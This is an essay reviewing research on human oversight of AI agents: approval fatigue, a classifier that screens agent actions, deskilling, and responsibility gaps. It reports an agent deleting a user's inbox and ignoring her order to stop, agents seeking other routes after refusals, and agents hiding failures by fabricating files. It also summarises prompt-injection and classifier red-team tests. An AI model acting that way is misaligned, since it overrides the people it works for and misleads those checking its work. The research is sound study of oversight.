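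Reviewers are also often confident when they have missed an error. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 hidden defects they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide, averaging 4.1 when they caught a defect and 3.5 when they missed one. They also spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and more of that time not typing, so how busy reviewers look could easily mislead a supervisor about how well they are checking.

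Sometimes a reviewer understands that an agent has exceeded its instructions and approves the action anyway. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded their requests. The 34 people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Thirty of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read private messages. Approving a helpful phone call is hardly a failure of oversight, so the share they did not block probably overstates how many errors they missed.

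### Stepping in before it is too late

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. She can review 3,600 / 30 = 120 actions an hour, so 180 of them, or 60%, go ahead without review. For n actions an hour and t seconds per review, where n × t is more than 3,600, the unreviewed share is

1 − 3,600 / (n × t)

If the agent has to wait for the reviewer's approval, she reviews every action, but the agent slows to 120 actions an hour and she can do no other work.

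Thirty seconds is a realistic time for one review. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with a short description and 39 seconds with the full log. At those speeds, a reviewer facing 300 actions an hour could check about 221 using short descriptions but only 93 using full logs. If she picked them at random and caught malicious requests at the rates in the experiment, she would stop about 33% of all malicious requests with short descriptions and 21% with full logs. Better information makes each review more reliable, but it can reduce the total number of errors caught unless fewer actions need review.

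Pressure to finish makes people hurry even when they could take longer. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review when short of time. Researchers call this approval fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, only three reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button simply to get rid of them.

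Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people stricter. Yan let another group write standing rules in advance, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Most of these participants chose rules that told the assistant to ask them each time, then approved two-thirds of the overreach it asked about. Overall, the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action.

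Denying a request may not stop the agent either, because developers design agents to look for another route when refused. The reviewer then has to recognise the second attempt as well. Yan also describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

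Anthropic, which sells an AI agent, published the largest experiment on approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with auto mode, in which a classifier (software that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks the agent's actions. An earlier Anthropic post explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones.

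Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command did not run either way.

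Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
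| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either a tester or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's.

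Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these figures compare people who saw it early with others who saw it late. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. Still, the drop is what research on vigilance would predict.

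### How far the experiment can be trusted

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. Its customers can leave the agent running longer if they do not have to approve each step, and it reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

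The testers also had nothing of their own to protect. A developer who would never delete her company's database might approve the same command in an environment built for a study, perhaps rightly assuming that it could do no harm. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The experiment cannot show which effect was larger.

Its most serious gap is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the human reviewers or the classifier. A classifier that blocked every command, including the safe ones, would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post partly fills this gap for the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. In the same tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger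 but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

People have done much better than 13.6% in other experiments, as the table shows.

| Experiment | How common the errors were | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Yan, with approval of every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
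| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 requests | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |

People caught more when errors were more common, which fits Mackworth's finding that rare events are hard to watch for. The tasks in the table differ too much to prove this, but the results do show that no single figure describes how well people review, and that experiments with many errors may overstate how well reviewers perform at work.

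### What users do with real permission prompts

Outside the experiment, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. This does not prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one request in a thousand were dangerous. Users' settings are better evidence that they do not want to review individual commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

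Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It used a model to grade the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly asked for.

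These percentages do not show how often each mode leads to serious harm, because they are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the published rates would mean about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

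Two outside firms also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%, and it improved even on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, so the classifier had very little to prevent. Neither test included human reviewers.

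Based on this evidence, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if they review few enough changes to read each one properly, but the experiment did not test such careful review.

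### Reviewers who approve more over time

Software projects use a slower kind of review, in which someone reads a proposed code change before it takes effect. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes proposed by AI agents in public projects. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months.

Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal groups. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last. The rise was smaller between the first and second halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first group to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The researchers think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something as they get used to it.

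They tested several other explanations:

- Reviewers might have approved more because of something that changed for everyone over those months. But when the researchers estimated the effects of experience and calendar date together, experience accounted for nearly all of the change.
- The later changes might have been easier to review, but their median size hardly altered.
- Reviewers might have become more lenient in general. In the same projects, however, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.
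- One agent might have improved. But people who reviewed several agents became more approving of three of the four by similar amounts. The fourth had too few reviews to give a reliable result.

These tests don't rule out that the agents' code got better. Developers updated all four agents during 2025, and a code change can be better without being shorter. Better agents would also explain why approval rose for their code and not for code written by people. The effect of a reviewer's experience is also hard to separate from that of calendar date, because reviewers gain experience as time passes.

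Yu and colleagues consider the fall in comments the best evidence for habituation, since reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents should still have inspected the code as closely. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is good. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of a growing backlog. Deciding between the explanations for the fall in comments would require comparing how many defects reviewers let through early and late.

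Every planted command in Anthropic's experiment was dangerous whenever it appeared, so the experiment avoids this problem. Its weakness is its artificial setting, whereas Yu and colleagues observed reviewers in real projects. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case that people become less careful with repetition, though neither shows how much damage this does in ordinary work.

### Whether explanations help

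One possible remedy is to have the agent explain what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that uses a web browser and keeps a record of its steps. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three reached the right answer.

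The second study compared summaries of the agent's work. When the answer was wrong, participants who saw a flowchart of the steps judged it correctly 39% of the time. Those who saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions were right 65% of the time. Each display was used with different tasks, so some of this gap may reflect differences in task difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

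An explanation can make reviewers more confident in their oversight without making it more effective. In the third study, an improved version of the checklist helped participants find errors faster but hardly changed how often they judged answers correctly. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Hossain and colleagues had somewhat more success with a display that states an action's consequences. In the auditor example, it says that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it. Volunteers who used this display approved 24% of malicious requests, compared with 32.5% for those who had the same facts in a chronological log. This difference could be due to chance. The display took its facts from a separate record of the agent's actions rather than from the agent's account, and the volunteers never saw an incorrect summary.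 A confident but incorrect summary could cause the automation bias the display is meant to reduce.

More information also made people refuse more legitimate requests, 14% with this display compared with 8% with a short description. This would matter a great deal if attacks were rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests were malicious and people behaved as they did in the experiment, this display would stop about 31 more attacks than the short description but also block nearly 580 more legitimate actions.

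Supervising an agent can also help people see what they would otherwise miss. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms and preselected options. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But some said they had focused on the agent and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

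### Where people still push back

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users who approve commands with little scrutiny evidently review plans more carefully.

A plan might get more attention because it arrives before the work starts, when the user has not yet sat through 50 similar requests. It also describes the task in ordinary language instead of a line of code. Most importantly, the user can check it against what she wants, which she knows better than the agent does.

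A high rejection rate does not show that people are good at finding errors in plans, because nobody has checked how many rejected plans were faulty. Many users may have rejected a sound plan because they had changed their minds or forgotten to mention something. Rejecting a plan for these reasons is still a form of control, and a classifier could not exercise it for them because it has to infer what they want from what they have already said.

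Approving an agent's plan does not protect against later errors. According to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. In the aquarium task, a user could have approved a sensible plan to look up and compare the prices. The agent made its mistake afterwards, when it failed to find one of the prices and guessed.

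## How reliance on AI weakens the skills that oversight needs

Most of the reviewers in these experiments missed errors within a single session, and a rest or a shorter queue might have helped some of them. People who rely on a machine for months or years may have a more lasting problem called deskilling, which is the loss of the ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over. A clerk who no longer knows how to check an invoice will miss a bad one even when she is alert.

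### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation might weaken the skills of industrial plant operators. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. They leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and expect them to watch the system and take over when it fails. But taking over requires skill, people keep a skill only by using it, and automation has removed the routine work that gave operators practice. Operators also have to take over when something unusual is happening, which demands more skill than routine work did.

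An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. He may also be unable to tell whether the plant's odd behaviour comes from a fault or from his own clumsy corrections. His knowledge of the plant fades too, since people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching could not replace practice, because people learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens.

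Even a skilled operator needs time to understand the current situation. Operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system does not have that time.

More reliable automation can make the lack of practice worse. Suppose ten reviewers share 50,000 cases a year, and their software makes a serious error in one case in 10,000. Each reviewer will face such an error about once every two years. If the software becomes ten times as reliable, each will face one about every twenty years. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

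Bainbridge explained why skills should fade, but not how quickly, and her argument does not apply equally to every job. She acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Benefits examiners whose software settles the simple claims still decide the hard ones, but they lose regular contact with ordinary claims, which may be how they learned to recognise odd ones.

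### Losing a skill and never learning it

The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that later operators would never have. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from a European medical society, warns of "never-skilling" if clinicians rely on AI before mastering the basics. *Ontological deskilling* explains that trainees may lose chances to repeat a task, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they have learned.

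Researchers can detect a lost skill by testing the same people before and after they start using AI. To find out whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill, researchers have to compare people who trained with AI to people who trained without it. A refresher course may restore a lost skill, but anyone who never learned the skill needs the original training.

The evidence about learners is limited and mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who learned to examine the bowel with AI to doctors who learned without it. Those who trained with AI did better in later examinations, but the study covered only six doctors.

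Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for signs of AI use in competitive programmers' practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among programmers who reached the ICPC, an international university contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards this pattern tended to perform better without AI. Yao does not conclude that AI generally helps people learn. People have to solve problems unaided to qualify for the contest, so those who let AI replace their practice may never have got that far. Programmers who are simply improving would also solve more problems at the first attempt.

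Working developers associate AI with both learning and skill loss. In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% reported significant learning benefits from AI, and the same proportion named skill degradation as a challenge. If everyone answered both questions, more than a quarter must have given both answers. The survey collected opinions and did not test skills, but both effects could occur in the same developer, who could learn a lot from an AI system's explanations of unfamiliar code while getting worse at solving problems alone.

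### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

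The researchers compared 795 patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 who had them in the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

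This was an observational study, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or because the additional patients had fewer. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

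The results with AI switched on are also hard to interpret. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than they found without it in the same period but less than the 28.4% they found before the centres introduced it. If reliance on AI caused the whole decline, the centres might have found more adenomas had they never introduced it. If the cause was workload or a change in patients, the software may have helped a little. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

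Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost a skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests this explanation and questions whether such experienced clinicians could lose a skill in three months. An experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them look for polyps, the growths that include adenomas. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software's marker might search less thoroughly without it. This could harm patients as much as a lost skill, but it might be easier to correct.

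### Studies that found no decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors' detection rate did not fall after they stopped using the software: they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had it and 30.0% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while using it (39.5%, up from 31.9%). After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers also found no lasting gain.

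Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. It appeared while doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. But Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. If using AI only some of the time were enough to lower detection, detection should have fallen there too. However, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a harmful effect.

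The Norwegian study does not rule out some loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, detection fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, and the margin of error allows for a fall of about five points. The software had not measurably improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The study also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so the doctors there may have missed mainly growths too small for the Norwegian study to include.

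*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Together, these studies show that experts' unaided performance may fall after AI is introduced, but they do not establish that it usually does. They also provide little evidence about people who have never worked without AI.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

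In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an agent do the work have fewer chances to look for evidence, consider other views or doubt a first impression, so they become less able to judge the agent's work. Learners may never develop that judgement. Experts are also at risk, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

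One cited study used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, and found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. The study is small and preliminary, and it is weak evidence of deskilling because people who hand part of a task to a machine may do less mental work at the time without losing the ability to do it.

Much of the other research concerns people who use AI for their own work, and overseeing an agent can be different. A caseworker still practises her judgement if she forms her own view of each claim before she sees the software's answer, but not if she clicks "approve" without reading. Oversight is therefore most likely to weaken the overseer's skills when it is passive, as it often is.

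Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and if they treat a user's approval as a sign of success, a careless approval counts as much as a careful one. Training could then favour outputs that people approve quickly, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. These outputs would make errors harder to notice and lead to more careless approvals, without any developer intending it. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

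| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who rely on AI become less able to check it | Mixed. Unaided detection fell in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian or Japanese one. |
| Reviewers become less careful with repetition | Reasonable. Anthropic's experiment and the study of code reviewers by Yu and colleagues both point this way. |
| Developers treat approvals as signs of success | Partial. Developers train on human feedback and often evaluate agents by user behaviour, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that approvals of agents' actions become training signals. |
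| Training makes agents' output easier to approve and harder to judge | Indirect. Users prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them, but this research is not about agents' plans. |
| The new output makes reviewers still less careful | Conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that has observed the whole loop. |

Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are shifting towards training models on feedback from AI systems, and worry that people's feedback will no longer reliably correct the models. But careless human approvals would then also have less influence on the models, which could weaken the loop.

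They also warn that an agent could hide its failures where it predicts that the overseer won't look. They cite evidence that agents can conceal failures, for example by fabricating files, but this evidence does not establish whether agents learn to exploit a particular overseer's habits.

### Which skills supervision depends on

Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe the Polish result as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on making sure the camera has shown the whole bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people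 need when AI is absent or misleading. In reply to this and other letters, the Polish team called its study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

The letter's comparison of AI to calculators helps to separate skills that supervisors need from those they can lose. Forgetting long division does little harm to someone's supervision of a calculator, because she can still estimate and notice when an answer is ten times too big. But a doctor who has to catch the polyps that AI misses needs the skill that the software has taken over.

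The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. It imagines a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and loses her sense of what a contract has left out. The proposed test is too strict for some kinds of supervision. A user can reject an agent's plan because it is not what she wants, even if she could never carry it out herself. The lawyer must still be able to recognise a missing clause, even if she drafts more slowly than she once did. The test is right for anyone who may have to take over from the AI, and Korteling and colleagues likewise argue that people must retain enough mastery of a task to do so when the machine fails.

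Another reply is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The data on Claude Code are some evidence of adaptation, because experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did. But people learn when to distrust a system partly by noticing its mistakes, so someone who never learned to recognise a mistake would find it hard to adapt.

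Better systems may also need less checking. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and a skilled reviewer catches half of them, leaving 50. If a new version makes only 10 errors in the same cases, at most 10 remain, even with a reviewer who has lost all her skill and catches none. A better system can therefore more than make up for a worse reviewer, provided its remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones.

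This calculation also assumes that the machine is working. If it breaks down, people may have to decide all 10,000 cases themselves, including the routine ones they have stopped practising. How much this matters depends on whether the work can wait. Bainbridge noted that a plant can shut down automatically if that is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised. A benefits agency could perhaps delay new claims for a day while engineers repaired its software. If the repair took months, the agency would need examiners who could still decide a claim from the beginning.

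## Whether autonomous systems leave no one responsible

Suppose an agency's software wrongly stops a disabled woman's benefit and she loses her home. The software's developers did not know it would make this mistake, and the caseworker who should have caught it has never decided a claim without software. Everyone involved has an excuse. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which blame seems fitting although no person meets the conditions for it.

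### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term. With a premise about machines that later writers spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it.
2. The developers of a learning system cannot foresee what it will do in a particular case.
3. The people who use the system do not control what it does either.
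4. The machine itself is not a fit subject of blame.
5. So when such a system causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

Matthias starts with ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In some accidents, nobody is responsible. For example, a technician on Earth whose radio signals take 20 minutes to reach a Mars rover may steer it into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame her, and society bears the cost.

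Now suppose the rover steers itself, choosing its route using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and a record of how difficult each stretch was. If it drives into a hole, the technician can reply that she gave no such command, and the programmer that his method was sound and the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias makes the same point about a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing him to miss an important meeting.

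The premise about developers rests on how engineers build such systems. In older rule-based programs, anyone can read the rules and correct them. A neural network stores learned information in the strengths of its many connections, so engineers can test how it behaves but cannot look that information up. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so they unavoidably make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to address the gap.

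His examples are dated, because most of today's language models do not keep changing their connections after release. But developers still cannot read what their models have learned, and agents encounter documents and websites that no developer has seen. The premise therefore still holds without the part about learning in use.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He asks who should be held responsible if one of them commits what would normally count as a war crime. He argues that the programmers built it to make its own choices, the commander's orders do not determine whom it attacks, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He adds the moral premise that a war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, whereas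 Matthias wanted morality and law to adapt to the machines.

### Four kinds of responsibility

The argument concerns blame, but people also expect other things from those who use AI. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, each of which AI can weaken in a different way.

| Kind of responsibility | What it means | Example of a gap |
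|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, because of what one intended, knew or controlled | A self-driving car causes an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | A doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that she made with AI. |
| Public accountability | A public official's duty to explain and justify conduct to a forum | Private contractors cannot or will not disclose why a state's welfare software failed. |
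| Active responsibility | Taking care in advance to prevent harm and promote shared goals | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on users' privacy is not her concern. |

One kind of gap can exist without the others. In the case of the lost home, the head of the agency might give a full public explanation even if nobody deserved blame. Or the developers might deserve blame for skipping a test, while the agency still could not tell the claimant why her payments stopped.

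For this reason, software that explains itself would close only some of the gaps. The fact that experts can work out why a system failed after months of study does not mean anyone could have predicted the failure. Blame does not always require an explanation, either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a military commander can be culpable if he knowingly uses an unpredictable system and it unlawfully kills civilians, even if he cannot explain what it did.

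The paper also gives reasons to care about gaps in culpability. People who expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. When no one is culpable, angry people may also blame a scapegoat. These predictions are plausible, but the paper does not measure how often they come true.

### Blame for the choice to deploy

The example of the commander illustrates a general reply to the argument, which is that a person can know she is taking a risk even if she cannot foresee the particular harm. Someone who lets an unpredictable dog off its lead in a playground cannot say which child it will bite, but that does not excuse them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the same reasoning to a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour.

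Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without warning customers of the dangers, but he treats that as separate from the question of who is responsible for stranding the executive. He also denies that statistics solve the problem, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not let anyone predict what a particular lift will do.

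The reply works well when the decision to deploy was reckless, but it is harder to apply when the decision was reasonable. Suppose that an agency's officials wrongly stop payments in 5 of every 10,000 cases and that well-tested software does so in 1 of every 10,000. Over 50,000 cases, using the software reduces wrongful stops from 25 to 5. If the agency also gives claimants a quick appeal, it is difficult to say what anyone did wrong, yet five people have still lost money they needed.

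Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that nobody may be culpable in such cases but deny that this is a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller consider AI acceptable on the same terms if it lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as technology allows.

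This is a problem for defenders of the gap. If the people who deployed the software took an unreasonable risk, they deserve blame. If the risk was reasonable, the harm looks like an accident, for which blame does not seem fitting. Neither case leaves a gap. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs similarly asks defenders to specify when gaps occur, and why anyone should worry about them if they do.

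Defenders have two answers. The first is that a machine's choice differs from a bridge's collapse. An autonomous weapon that shoots surrendering soldiers selects them as targets, and a human soldier who did the same would be a war criminal. This explains why people look for someone to blame, but they may be wrong to. If the weapon does not understand what surrender is, its action may be more like the bridge's collapse than a war crime.

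The other answer seems to me more a practical objection than a philosophical one. Engineers know roughly how much care a bridge requires, but nobody has settled this for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the phrase "as low as technologically feasible" would leave the decision to technical experts. They point out that courts have moved away from letting doctors alone define medical negligence, because a profession may set standards that suit its members. Designers may also be unable to tell beforehand whether a system discriminates, and so whether it meets a standard of fairness.

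This uncertainty is a real problem for courts and victims, but someone may still be to blame even if people do not yet know who.

### Whether users or machines can take the blame

The premise that users lack control depends on what counts as control. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander who sends soldiers into a village does not aim their rifles, but she decides whether they will be there at all, and she makes the same decision when she sends a machine.

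When a soldier commits a crime against orders, he takes most of the blame and his commander takes some for supervising him badly. If a machine does the same, no one takes the soldier's share. Someone who believes in a responsibility gap can therefore accept Himmelreich's point and still hold that some of the blame falls on no one.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose filling the gap by having a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, an arrangement they call a "blank check". This could give victims someone to question and the public someone to dismiss. But it could not make that person blameworthy, because people deserve blame for what they did, not for what they agreed to answer for. A general who accepts responsibility and then takes every sensible precaution has done nothing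 wrong, even if the machines cause harm.

Holding an agent's user answerable for it regardless of fault avoids this difficulty because it does not mean that she is guilty. Baum and colleagues describe this kind of responsibility as a relation in which she owes others her reasons. They also distinguish failures in specifying the agent's rules, in translating them into something the system can follow, in the agent's compliance with them, and in the user's later inspection. Where to look for responsibility depends on the kind of failure. A user who wrote careless rules for her AI secretary must explain her own fault. If the agent broke good rules, she may be able to trace the failure to its developer.

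Few writers in this dispute want to blame the machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the underlying worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) comes closest to rejecting this objection. It argues that the several ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with machines. For instance, demanding better conduct in future makes some sense even when the wrongdoer cannot feel guilt.

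Engineers can correct a machine, which may protect the next claimant, but this is closer to repairing a lift than to blaming an official. The woman who lost her home might reasonably want an apology from someone who understands what happened to her, and a software update does not give her one. Tigard's argument is therefore a better answer to the claim that nobody can respond to the harm than to the claim that nobody is culpable.

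### When a gap might be welcome

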